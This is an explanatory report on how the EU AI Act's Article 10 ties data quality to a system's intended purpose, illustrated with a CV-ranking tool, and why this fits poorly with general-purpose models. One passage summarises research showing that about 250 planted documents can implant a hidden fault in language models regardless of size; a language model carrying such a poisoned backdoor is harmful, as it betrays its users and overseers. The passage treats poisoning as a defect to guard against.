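# Data quality rules based on intended purpose, and general-purpose AI models

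## Product-safety law, AI systems and AI models

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI outright. For other sensitive uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring, companies may sell AI only if it meets a list of requirements. One requirement is that the data behind the product must suit its "intended purpose", the use that its maker states for it. This works well enough when a company gathers data to build one product. But many AI products now run on general-purpose models, like those behind chat assistants, which another company has typically trained on enormous amounts of text long before anyone thought of using them to sort job applications. What the data rule requires in such cases, and from whom, depends on how the Act separates AI systems from AI models. The rules for systems come from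 a much older body of law, written for toys, lifts and pressure vessels.

### How product-safety law works

European lawmakers once wrote detailed technical rules for products, and the work was slow because, until 1986, every member state had to agree to them. In 1985 the member states' ministers settled on a different method, the "New Approach", in which a law sets only the essential requirements, the level of safety that a product must reach, and leaves the engineering details to technical standards. The New Legislative Framework, a 2008 package, added rules on who assesses products, who supervises the assessors, and what each company in the supply chain must do. It includes a template that doesn't bind companies by itself, but lawmakers copy its definitions and procedures into each new product law. The European Commission's overview page, *New legislative framework*, lists thirty laws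 that follow the template or build on it, including the AI Act and laws on medical devices and lifts.

Under these laws, a manufacturer first sets its product's intended use through its instructions and other product information. It must also allow for reasonably foreseeable use, meaning use that follows from lawful and readily predictable behaviour. This duty has limits. For example, if a company makes a machine tool for trained workers under supervision and a rental shop rents it to untrained customers, the company is not responsible for the result.

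Every later step is based on that statement of use. The manufacturer assesses the risks the product poses in that use and tests it against the essential requirements. If the manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. If it chooses another solution, it must prove that the solution is good enough. The product then undergoes a conformity assessment. The manufacturer does this itself for simple products, but the law may require an independent body for riskier ones. The manufacturer then signs a declaration, puts the CE marking on the product and may sell it anywhere in the EU.

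The manufacturer remains responsible for the product after the sale. National market surveillance authorities can check the product against its intended purpose and the foreseeable conditions of use, and can have it recalled if it is dangerous. An importer or distributor that modifies the product, or sells it under its own name, takes on the manufacturer's duties.

The scheme assumes that the maker knows how the product will be used and that the product is finished at some point. Both assumptions were under some strain even before AI. The Commission's 2022 evaluation found the framework effective but suggested considering an update to deal with digitalisation and complex value chains. Ashton (2026), in *European product act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, points out that the framework concentrates on the moment a product first reaches the market. That fits badly with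 goods that are later repaired or recycled. Ashton is writing about the circular economy, but software that its maker keeps updating seems to raise the same difficulty. The Commission's work programme scheduled a reform of the framework for the third quarter of 2026.

### High-risk AI systems

The AI Act adopts this scheme for AI systems it classes as high-risk. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an independent check under one of the laws in the Act's Annex I, such as the rules on medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment, exam scoring and credit decisions.

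Much like product law, Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use for which the provider (the Act's word for the manufacturer) intends the system, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. In 2026 lawmakers tightened the definition of a safety component, and the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that an AI system has a safety function when its purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component whatever its provider calls it.

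The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and security. Article 10 also sets data quality requirements based on the system's intended purpose. The provider then carries out a conformity assessment, signs a declaration, affixes the CE marking, and monitors the system once customers are using it. For nearly all the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body.

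The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. They missed the first deadline, April 2025, and a second in August 2025. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, one standard has come out, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The rest are still in development, so a company that wants to meet the data requirement has no harmonised standard to follow. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four. At the six-year average, standards requested in May 2023 would be finished in 2029, after the last of the Act's high-risk deadlines.

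### Models and systems

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act covered only AI systems. Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, objected that it assumed a linear industry in which one company puts one system on the market and is responsible for it. They distinguished seven arrangements between the companies that supply code, data, models and finished software, and treated general-purpose models as needing a separate approach. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then added a chapter on general-purpose AI models during the negotiations.

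A model is the trained core of an AI product. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. People can use a model only once someone has put it into software with an interface, instructions and some connection to its users. The model and this software together make up the system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on OpenAI's GPT models. The Act calls a chat assistant like this a general-purpose AI system because it can serve many purposes.

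The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different systems. This is hard to apply in borderline cases, so the Commission added a rule of thumb in July 2025. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model generally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps by a computer) and it can generate text, audio, images or video. The threshold is only indicative. A model below it can still count if it is general enough, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, and the Commission treats the ability to generate language as a strong sign of generality. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model belongs to the most advanced class, models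 with systemic risk, which carry further duties.

None of these tests refers to a particular use. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The chapter on models therefore has no equivalent of the intended purpose. It mainly requires providers to document the model, give information to the companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission has also not requested harmonised standards for models. It points instead to a voluntary Code of Practice, which does not bring the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

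### How a general-purpose model comes to do one job

Four techniques turn a general-purpose model into something that does a particular job. They use different data at different times, and different companies often apply them.

Pre-training comes first and uses most of the computing power. The developer gives the model an enormous, mostly general body of text, often with images and computer code, and has it repeatedly predict missing or following pieces. After each round, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next predictions. The developer chooses this material for its breadth rather than for a single use.

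In fine-tuning, a developer continues training a model on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. The model provider nearly always does some of this itself, so that the model follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. As Freshfields explains, the Commission treats this fine-tuning as part of a single model's lifecycle, which starts with the first large pre-training run and continues through later development and the model's time on the market. Other companies can also fine-tune the model to adapt it to their trade.

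Prompting can change what a product does, sometimes a great deal, without changing the model's parameters. A prompt is the text that goes into the model with each request. A company can put standing instructions there ("score this application from 1 to 10 against the following criteria"), perhaps with a few worked examples. Retrieval at run time extends this method. Software searches a store of documents and adds the passages relevant to the request to the prompt, so that the model can use facts that were not in its training data. Changing the documents therefore also changes what the product does, but not the model.

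### Who is who

The Act assigns duties by role. A model provider develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A downstream provider is the provider of an AI system that integrates a model, regardless of who made the model. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as an employer or a bank. One firm can hold several roles at once. For example, a model provider that sells its own chat assistant is also the provider of that system. A company's role can also change depending on what it does to a system, just as the role of a lift or toy distributor can change depending on what it does to the product.

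The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities generally supervise systems. A large exception has applied since July 2026. If one company or group makes both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office also supervises the system, though not in some fields such as regulated products and critical infrastructure.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

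The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its rules due to apply in stages, but lawmakers have since postponed the later stages. They did so through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is dated 8 July 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), it was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later. According to the recitals, standards were late and member states were late in setting up their authorities and conformity assessment bodies, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Omnibus moved the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. It also made smaller changes to the article on data and to the duties of suppliers, but left the dates for the chapter on general-purpose AI models unchanged.

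| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, including fines; most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 August 2027 | End of the transition period for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I |

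Under the amended Article 111, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear how long a product built on another company's model could remain exempt. Providers replace their models often, and the authorities will need to clarify whether a new model in an existing product counts as a significant design change.

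### A tool that ranks CVs

A small software company might want to sell employers a tool for ranking job applications. It uses a provider's general-purpose model instead of training its own. The company's software sends requests to the model over the internet through an application programming interface (API), and the model stays on the provider's servers.

For each vacancy, the tool retrieves the employer's job description and puts it into a prompt with the company's own instructions and one applicant's CV. The model returns a score and a short reason. The tool repeats this for every applicant and shows the recruiter a sorted list. The company may also pay to fine-tune the model on old applications that recruiters have rated. Its instructions for use give the tool's purpose as ranking applications for office jobs in Germany and Austria, with a recruiter making the final choice.

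That sentence puts the company's product in Annex III. *AI Act*, the European Commission's general page on the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI. The Act exempts some systems with a listed purpose from the high-risk label, such as those that perform only a narrow preparatory task, but it never exempts systems that profile people, and scoring applicants from their CVs is hard to describe as anything other than profiling. The software company is therefore a downstream provider and must meet the high-risk requirements, including those on data, from 2 December 2027. The employer is the deployer. The company behind the model is a model provider, whose duties have applied since August 2025 and do not depend on whether anyone uses the model for recruitment.

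The model provider holds the pre-training data and its own fine-tuning data, and the software company can inspect neither. The software company holds its prompts, any rated applications it used for fine-tuning, and the CVs it uses to test the tool. The employer holds the job descriptions, the applications it receives and the record of whom it hired.

In 2022, Engler and Renda recommended that the Act discourage API access to general-purpose models for high-risk uses, because such access lets companies put systems on the market that they "cannot fully observe, let alone control". The Act as adopted contains no such rule, and the software company may build its tool using API access.

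## How Article 10 defines data quality by intended purpose

Article 10 of the Act sets out the data duties of the software company with the CV tool. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the text as amended by the Digital Omnibus. The provider has to compare its data with the use it has stated for the system, and the article sets no minimum data set size or maximum error rate. The same collection of old job applications can therefore be good enough for one product but not for another.

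### What counts as the intended purpose

Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose depends only on what the provider intends, not on what a customer wants to do with it or what the software could do. It includes "the specific context and conditions of use", so "ranking job applications" would be too vague. The software company's sentence comes closer because it specifies office jobs in Germany and Austria, with a recruiter making the final choice.

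Sales material counts as evidence of the provider's intention, just as the instructions do, so a company can't rely on a narrow purpose in the manual while advertising a broader one. Suppose the instructions limit the CV tool to office jobs, but the website offers it to employers in every industry. The data may then have to suit applications from bus drivers too. The definition has no rule for documents that contradict each other. An authority would probably hold the company to its widest public claim, because otherwise one line in the manual could exempt the company from the data requirements for uses it advertises.

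Within those limits, the provider decides how demanding the data test will be by choosing the intended purpose. A tool for office jobs in two countries needs less varied data than a tool for every job in the EU. A narrower purpose also means fewer sales, because deployers must use a high-risk system according to its instructions.

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that does not accord with the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a manager might run the CVs of existing staff through the tool to decide whom to make redundant. The software company must consider such risks in its risk management and warn about them in its instructions. But Article 10 doesn't mention misuse, so the company need not collect data on people facing redundancy. A provider that expects customers to use its tool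 for other purposes can often warn them instead of improving its data. However, if its sales staff keep pitching the tool to bus companies, their statements become part of the intended purpose.

The "original purpose" in Article 10(2)(b) is different from the intended purpose. It is the reason someone first collected personal data, and the term comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Applicants sent in the software company's old CVs to get a particular job, and training a commercial ranking product is a different purpose. Article 10 requires the company to keep track of the original purpose, but the GDPR determines whether the company may reuse the CVs at all. The company might be barred from using CVs that match the tool's future applicants perfectly, or be free to use CVs that come from the wrong kind of applicant.

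### How the provider must manage its data

Paragraph 1 covers high-risk systems whose development involves training AI models with data. Their providers must use training, validation and testing data sets that meet the criteria in the later paragraphs. Developers adjust a model's parameters on the training data and use the validation data to compare versions and choose settings. They hold back the testing data for an independent check before the product goes on sale. The Omnibus slightly reworded paragraph 1 and deleted paragraph 5, whose rule on using sensitive personal data for bias checks is now in Article 4a. It did not change paragraphs 2 to 4, which contain the purpose test.

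Paragraph 2 requires data governance and management practices "appropriate for the intended purpose" and lists eight things they must cover. For the CV tool, the company would explain its design choices (a), such as training on recruiters' ratings instead of employers' final hiring decisions. It would record where the CVs came from and why people originally sent them (b), and how it prepared them (c), perhaps by removing photos or grouping similar job titles. It would also have to state its assumptions about what the data measure and represent (d), which may be the most useful of the eight requirements. A recruiter's rating is supposed to measure how well an applicant suits a job, but it may partly measure how much the recruiter liked the CV's layout. The company must also assess whether enough suitable data are available (e).

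The other three points are about finding and fixing problems. The company must examine the data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination (f), and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them (g). Point (f) applies especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. If the tool ranks older applicants low, employers will hire fewer of them, and next year's data will contain fewer older people who did well. Under point (h), the company must identify any gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

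*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides the ways of checking an AI system into controls, such as documentation and management routines, and tests that measure something. Paragraph 2 mostly covers controls. A company could keep excellent records of a poor data set, so the article also needs criteria for the data themselves.

### The quality criteria and the setting of use

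Under paragraph 3, data sets must be relevant and "sufficiently representative". They must also be complete and contain no errors, though only "to the best extent possible". The provider judges all of this "in view of the intended purpose". The data must also have appropriate statistical properties, including for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

The qualifier "to the best extent possible" applies only to errors and completeness, so a company that has made a serious effort can defend some remaining mistakes. Representativeness must be "sufficient", which depends on the use and not on the company's effort. A company that can't find data on an important group of applicants therefore has a gap under point (h), which it must fill or avoid by narrowing the purpose.

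"Complete" also means more in Article 10 than it usually does to engineers. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026) compares the vocabulary of data engineering with that of the GDPR and the AI Act. Engineers often check completeness record by record, by looking for blank fields. The Act also applies completeness to whole populations, so a file of 10,000 CVs with no blank fields can be incomplete because it leaves out certain people. The comparison has no AI Act entry for timeliness, whereas the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data up to date where necessary. A provider with ten-year-old CVs would have to judge their age under "relevant".

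Paragraph 4 also requires data sets to take into account the features of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the provider intends the system to be used, "to the extent required by the intended purpose". For the CV tool, geographical features include the different names that Germany and Austria give their school-leaving exams. Behavioural features might include how many applicants now write their CVs with a chatbot. Article 42 gives providers an incentive to use data that reflect the system's setting, because authorities then presume that a system trained and tested on such data meets paragraph 4, even without a harmonised standard.

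In all, the provider's stated use sets the yardstick at five places in Article 10:

| Place | Wording | What the provider must judge by its stated use |
|---|---|---|
| 10(2), opening | "appropriate for the intended purpose" | All data governance practices, (a) to (h) |
| 10(3), first sentence | "in view of the intended purpose" | Relevance, representativeness, errors, completeness |
| 10(3), second sentence | "intended to be used" | Which people or groups the statistics must fit |
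| 10(4) | "to the extent required by the intended purpose" | How closely the data must reflect the setting |
| 10(4) | "intended to be used" | Which setting counts |

Paragraph 6 covers high-risk systems whose developers do not use techniques that involve training models, such as software that awards points according to handwritten rules. It applies paragraphs 2 to 4 only to the testing data for these systems and adds no quality standard of its own. The wording does not make clear whether a company can rely on this exception if it trains nothing itself but builds on a model that another firm has trained.

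### Ten thousand CVs

Suppose the software company has 10,000 CVs, of which 400, or 4%, come from applicants over 55. Whether that is enough depends on the stated use. If the customer runs a graduate scheme where 2% of applicants are over 55, the set contains more older applicants than it strictly needs. If the customer is a bus company where 30% are over 55, the set contains far too few.

Suppose the tool misjudges 5% of younger applicants and 20% of older ones, because it has seen few careers like theirs. Its average error then depends on who applies:

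| Group of applicants | Share over 55 | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| The company's 10,000 CVs | 4% | 5.6% |
| Graduate scheme | 2% | 5.3% |
| Bus company | 30% | 9.5% |

If the company tests the tool on CVs with the same mix as its collection, it will find an error rate of about 5.6%. That is a fair forecast for the graduate scheme but a misleading one for the bus company, even though the arithmetic is correct.

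One remedy is to weight the CVs, counting each older applicant's 7.5 times (30% divided by 4%) and each younger applicant's about 0.73 times (70% divided by 96%), to match the bus company's mix. This corrects the average error, but it adds no information about older applicants, who still account for only 400 CVs. Statisticians express the lost precision in estimating an average as an effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 3,600, roughly a third of the actual number of CVs.

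The number of people in a group matters as well as their share. If the company holds back 1,000 CVs for testing, about 40 will come from people over 55. If the tool misjudges 8 of these 40, the measured error is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8% to 32%, so the company couldn't tell a moderate problem from a severe one. With 300 older applicants and the same error rate, the interval would shrink to roughly 15% to 25%. A test set that copied the graduate scheme's mix would contain just 20 older applicants, and the interval would be even wider than with 40. It therefore makes sense to read "sufficiently representative" as allowing, and sometimes requiring, more than a group's proportional share.

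The older applicants in the data must also resemble the ones who will apply. If the 400 are mostly accountants and managers, adding more of the same would raise the percentage but do little to improve how the tool assesses drivers, whose CVs may consist of a licence and twenty years with one employer. To reach 30% by adding only older applicants, the company would need about 3,700 more CVs, and these should come from people applying for driving jobs. Paragraph 3 lets providers meet the criteria through a combination of data sets, so the company could add a separate collection of driver applications. It is less clear whether the paragraph also lets a well-balanced testing set make up for an unbalanced training set, since testing can reveal that a model handles older drivers badly but cannot correct the problem.

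The company could also leave its data unchanged and state in its instructions and sales material that the tool is not for driving jobs. That would satisfy Article 10, but it would leave the bus company without a tool.

Representative data don't guarantee fair results. In the graduate scheme, applicants over 55 still face an error rate four times as high as everyone else's, which the company has to address under the bias duties in points (f) and (g). If the recruiters who rated the CVs marked older people down, training the tool on another 3,700 CVs rated the same way would only reinforce that bias.

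### From "free of errors" to "the best extent possible"

The Commission's April 2021 proposal was blunter, requiring data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The words "in view of the intended purpose" appeared only in a recital, part of the explanatory preamble, and paragraph 2 required only that governance practices be "appropriate".

No company could have complied with a literal reading of this requirement. Any large collection of CVs contains wrong dates and inflated job titles, and a company has no way to check them all. Data can be judged complete only once someone has decided what they are for. The requirement also conflicted with techniques that protect people's privacy by deliberately blurring or removing details. The final recitals make clear that the wording on errors and completeness should not affect the use of such techniques.

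In December 2022, the member states' ministers agreed on a position that added "to the best extent possible" before "free of errors and complete". They said their changes made the high-risk requirements more technically feasible and less burdensome, and gave data quality as an example. Parliament's version of June 2023 required data sets to be "sufficiently representative", "appropriately vetted for errors" and as complete as possible in view of the intended purpose. The final text uses the ministers' wording on errors and Parliament's on representativeness and purpose. The negotiators also tied the governance practices in paragraph 2 to the intended purpose.

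This made the rule workable but vaguer. The Act doesn't specify whether "possible" means possible with current technology or on a small company's budget, and the difference could be large for a firm that would have to pay people to check CVs by hand.

The summary that the Commission places above the text of Article 10, and marks as not legally binding, still uses the old phrase "free of errors" without any qualifier. It also describes the requirements as applying to all data sets, even where no training takes place, although paragraph 6 limits them to testing data in that case. Wang and colleagues quote the qualified wording in their discussion, but their comparison table lists Article 10(3) as requiring error-free data. A small company that relies on summaries like these could easily believe that the law requires data with no errors at all.

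### The draft standards on data sets and bias

A company still needs some method for deciding when its data are "sufficiently" representative. CEN and CENELEC are drafting two European standards that should provide one, prEN 18284 on data sets and prEN 18283 on bias. As groundwork, they published a technical report in 2024 that adapts data quality measures from international standards, according to iTeh Standards' *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context*. But *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of the standards bodies, points out that the report is a recommendation and not a standard. Following it therefore brings no presumption of conformity.

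The data set standard stays close to the criteria of Article 10(3). According to *Quality and governance of datasets in AI* by DIN, Germany's standards body, it covers training, validation and testing data and defines ways to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. Davenport (2025), convenor of the working group that is writing both standards, outlined a draft from June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The draft covered a data set's life from planning through raw data and annotations (the labels that people add) to release, maintenance and retirement. It had sections on deliberately poisoned data and on keeping testing data independent in meaning from the training data. For a CV tool, this would presumably rule out testing on a reworded copy of a CV from the training data.

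The bias standard covers both the data and the design of the algorithm. Its scope, as given in DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". Here too, the company's own description of its product helps determine what the standard covers.

According to *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026), the current draft would require a provider to identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include age. For each risk, the provider must choose and justify a measure of bias, and it must set its tolerance for error before running any tests. The results go into a "bias profile" in the technical documentation. The provider must test both the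 data and the system's output, but the draft only recommends checking what happens to people once the system is in use.

The choice of measure matters because measures can conflict. Napolitano imagines 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 50 qualified people in one and 20 in the other. A tool that recommends 30 people from each group treats the groups equally by one measure. A tool that recommends 80% of the qualified people in each group, 40 and 16, treats them equally by another. The draft acknowledges that a provider can't optimise every measure at once and leaves the choice to the provider. Napolitano objects that applicants have no right to learn in advance which measure a provider chose, because only the company and the authorities see the bias profile.

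Both drafts have taken longer than planned. In February 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, gave 15 June as the target for sending them to the Commission. They had reached the Commission by 10 July, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) forecast public consultations on both in September. The bias draft opened for comment in October.

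Only the quality management standard has finished the process. CEN-CENELEC sent out the draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), for comment in October 2025. It drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough support in the first round, according to ETUC. The EU cited the finished standard in its Official Journal in October 2026. If the bias standard takes the same twelve months, it will arrive in October 2027, weeks before the high-risk rules for recruitment apply on 2 December. A company that waited for it would have almost no time to collect missing data.

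Outsiders also find it hard to follow the work. The newsletter notes that all ongoing standards projects are confidential, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a late-November request that the Commission make the process more open.

### What practitioners do now

Wang and colleagues also ran a survey that gives some idea of how far ordinary practice is from Article 10. They began recruiting in November 2024 through contacts at more than 50 organisations, whom they asked to pass the link on, and also posted it in online communities. Of the 250 people who started, 185 in 24 EU countries gave usable answers. These respondents included data scientists, engineers, product managers and others who work on machine learning products. To encourage honest answers, the researchers asked only about daily work and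 never mentioned legal duties.

This kind of sampling reaches people who are connected to the researchers and interested in the topic. Almost 30% of respondents worked for organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Many of the respondents' products would not count as high-risk, so the results describe data work in general and can't be used to estimate how many companies would comply with Article 10.

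Filling in missing values was the most common activity, selected by 66% of respondents (95% confidence interval: 59–72%), followed by aligning data with the project's goals (54%) and checking accuracy (50%). Aligning data with goals is the nearest thing in the survey to a purpose test, and it is encouraging that about half already do it without a legal duty. But a project's intended purpose has to include the people and conditions of use, so it is not the same as the project's goals. Filling in missing values also wouldn't help the bus company, whose data is missing people.

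The answers about project stages show the same pattern. For the design and collection of data sets, respondents named relevance 86 times and fairness 23 times. A company can most cheaply find more older drivers at this stage, as Wang and colleagues also argue when they recommend moving bias checks earlier, into data set design.

Of the respondents, 41% reported a lack of documentation and 30% reported biased data. Those who took steps to ensure fair representation were considerably more likely to report biased data as an unsolved problem (a correlation of about 0.58). The most likely explanation, which Wang and colleagues also favour, is that teams take these steps where bias is already visible or hard to remove. People may also notice bias only once they look for it, in which case the 30% is too low.

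Respondents who worked with their company's lawyers were familiar with more aspects of data protection law (3.8 on average, against 1.9 for the others) and felt responsible for more of them (2.4 against 1.3). The survey can't show that the lawyers caused the difference, since heavily regulated employers, such as hospitals, may train their staff better and also employ more lawyers. But Article 10 makes contact with lawyers hard to avoid, because the legal or sales department will often write the statement of intended purpose, and the engineers need to know what it covers before they choose the data.

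## Why that test has no settled answer for a general-purpose model

A software company that trains its own CV tool from scratch can work in the order that Article 10 assumes: it writes down the purpose, then collects data to suit it. If it builds on a general-purpose model, most of the data come first, and another firm chose them. The difficulty is easiest to examine as an argument with five premises:

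1. Article 10's quality criteria compare a data set with a purpose.
2. The developer of a general-purpose model trains it before anyone has fixed its uses.
3. The criteria therefore have no complete answer when the developer chooses the data.
4. The company that later fixes the purpose cannot inspect those data.
5. Flaws in the pre-training data can survive adaptation to a use, and tests of the finished product can miss them.

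If all five premises hold, part of the data behind the product is never judged by its fitness for the product's use. Premises 1 to 4 are enough to show this. Premise 5 explains why it matters, because the missing check would make little difference if fine-tuning removed every inherited flaw or testing always caught the rest. Each premise has exceptions. Premise 5 has the most research behind it, and a good part of that research points against it.

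### Defects that spoil data for any use

Premise 1 describes Article 10 fairly, but some data defects matter whatever the purpose. If a faulty scraper turns web pages into random symbols, the result is useless for both ranking CVs and translating recipes. A developer can look for such defects before anyone has decided what the model will be used for.

Planted documents are a more serious example. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 malicious documents could put a hidden fault into models of every size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was no better protected, even though the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. So a developer can't count on volume to dilute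 bad documents, and it is hard to think of a product for which a planted fault would be acceptable.

Unlawful content is also a defect whatever the use, but for a different reason. A model probably learns as much from a pirated textbook as from a licensed copy. The defect is in how the developer obtained the text, and the developer can check that without knowing what customers will build.

Beyond these cases, few defects are universal. Many developers filter out toxic text, for example, but it is not a defect for every purpose. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently selected text. Removing more toxic documents made the models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. The models that recognised it best were trained on data from which the least toxic documents had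 been removed. Toxic documents are therefore a defect in the data for a customer service assistant but useful in the data for a moderation tool.

Toxic text may even help a developer that wants a polite model. According to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), models pre-trained on more toxic text produced more toxic output at first, but developers could train the toxicity out more easily. The advantage seems to shrink if the share of toxic text becomes too large.

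Filters for general "quality" come closer to a standard that doesn't depend on purpose. Longpre and colleagues used an automatic classifier that scores documents by their similarity to sources such as Wikipedia and books. When they dropped the lowest-scoring 9% of a web corpus, the model answered questions better in every subject area they tested except books, where it did 2% worse. The gains were about 6% in biomedicine and academic subjects. When they dropped 54% of the documents, the model did 7% worse on questions about books, although its average across subjects was still slightly above that of the unfiltered model.

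The objection therefore holds for garbled, planted and unlawful text, and partly for text of very low quality. A model provider can judge these in advance and has no good excuse for not doing so. But this is only a small part of what Article 10 covers. Relevance, representativeness and fit with the setting can only be judged against a particular use, and the same is true of many errors. For example, a CV with an invented degree is an error in data for salary statistics but useful in data for training a fraud detector.

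### Text prediction and foreseeable uses as purposes

One could reply to premise 2 that the developer's purpose during pre-training is to build a model that predicts text well. The quality test could then apply as usual, with the world's text in place of the applicants for office jobs.

A corpus can pass this test because of the same features that make it unsuitable later. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked stereotypes in language models across more than 780 versions saved during training. Their tests use pairs of sentences that differ only in whether a description fits a stereotype, such as calling a whole nation lazy or diligent. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model rates the stereotyped sentence as more probable, so 50% is neutral. In the smallest version of OLMo 2, an open model, the score rose most sharply during about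 the first 7% of pre-training, alongside general language ability. The model also tended to favour sentences whose words often appear together in its training text.

Yahia and colleagues suggest that a model picks up stereotypes through the same statistics that teach it language. They show only a correlation, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, a corpus that faithfully represents the web suits text prediction and, for the same reason, passes the web's stereotypes on to the model. Text prediction is a purpose in a sense, but judging the data by it would not help a recruiter.

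Judging the data against foreseeable uses is a better option. In 2026, any large developer can foresee that customers will use its model to screen job applicants, and product law already takes foreseeable use into account. Under Article 10, however, data is judged only against the intended purpose.

Lawmakers could change that, but the developer would still have to choose one body of text for uses with conflicting requirements, as the toxicity filters show. "Recruitment" is also too broad a description to test data against, since it doesn't specify the country, the occupations or the age of the applicants. A developer could still list a dozen likely uses and check its data for glaring gaps in each, such as a lack of German text about manual jobs, which would be worth doing but a partial answer at best.

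*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) places the difficulty later. It argues that the Act tacitly assumes developers can set meaningful bounds for a system at deployment, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company has a clear role. It describes this approach as arguably appropriate for generative AI in general but brittle for AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. Drawing the line at agents seems reasonable for most of the Act's duties, since the CV tool has a clear purpose by the time it goes on sale. The data rules run into difficulty earlier, because pre-training ends long before deployment. Agents make this worse, because an employer can create a new use by telling a general assistant to "deal with the applications", after all the data choices have been made and possibly without a downstream provider.

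### Making up for gaps with later data

According to Premise 3, whether the data meet the criteria has no complete answer when the developer chooses the data. But Article 10 lets providers meet the criteria through a combination of data sets, so perhaps the answer can come later. On this reading, the pre-training text supplies general language, the software company adds the CVs of older bus drivers, and the two are representative together, though neither is alone.

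This is the best legal reply to the argument, and it probably works for some gaps. But someone has to judge the combination, and the arithmetic that worked for the bus company doesn't work here. If the software company adds 10,000 CVs of 500 words each to a corpus of a trillion words, the 5 million new words are about 0.0005% of the total, so by share the combination is almost exactly as unrepresentative as before.

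However, the effect of training data doesn't depend only on its share of the total. Fine-tuning on a small set of similar examples can change a model's behaviour far more than scattering the same examples through the pre-training text. The planted documents also had their effect at a tiny share, although they were unusual enough that ordinary documents might not behave the same way. A company therefore has to train the model and test it to find out whether 10,000 CVs are enough to offset whatever the larger corpus contains, because no simple calculation can predict this.

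Relevance is just as hard to judge from the data. Longpre and colleagues removed one type of source at a time from a mixed corpus and measured the effect on question answering. Removing the general web crawl made the model 5.9% worse on academic questions, while removing the academic papers made it 2.2% better on them. They suspect that the web crawl covers so many topics that it already contains most of the useful academic material. Someone who selected data by subject would have kept the papers and might well have dropped the crawl.

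They advised developers to include as many kinds of sources as possible, even ones that seem unrelated to the task. This suggests a limited exception to premise 3, because a very broad corpus is likely to be relevant to almost any purpose. Its breadth doesn't necessarily make it representative for any particular purpose.

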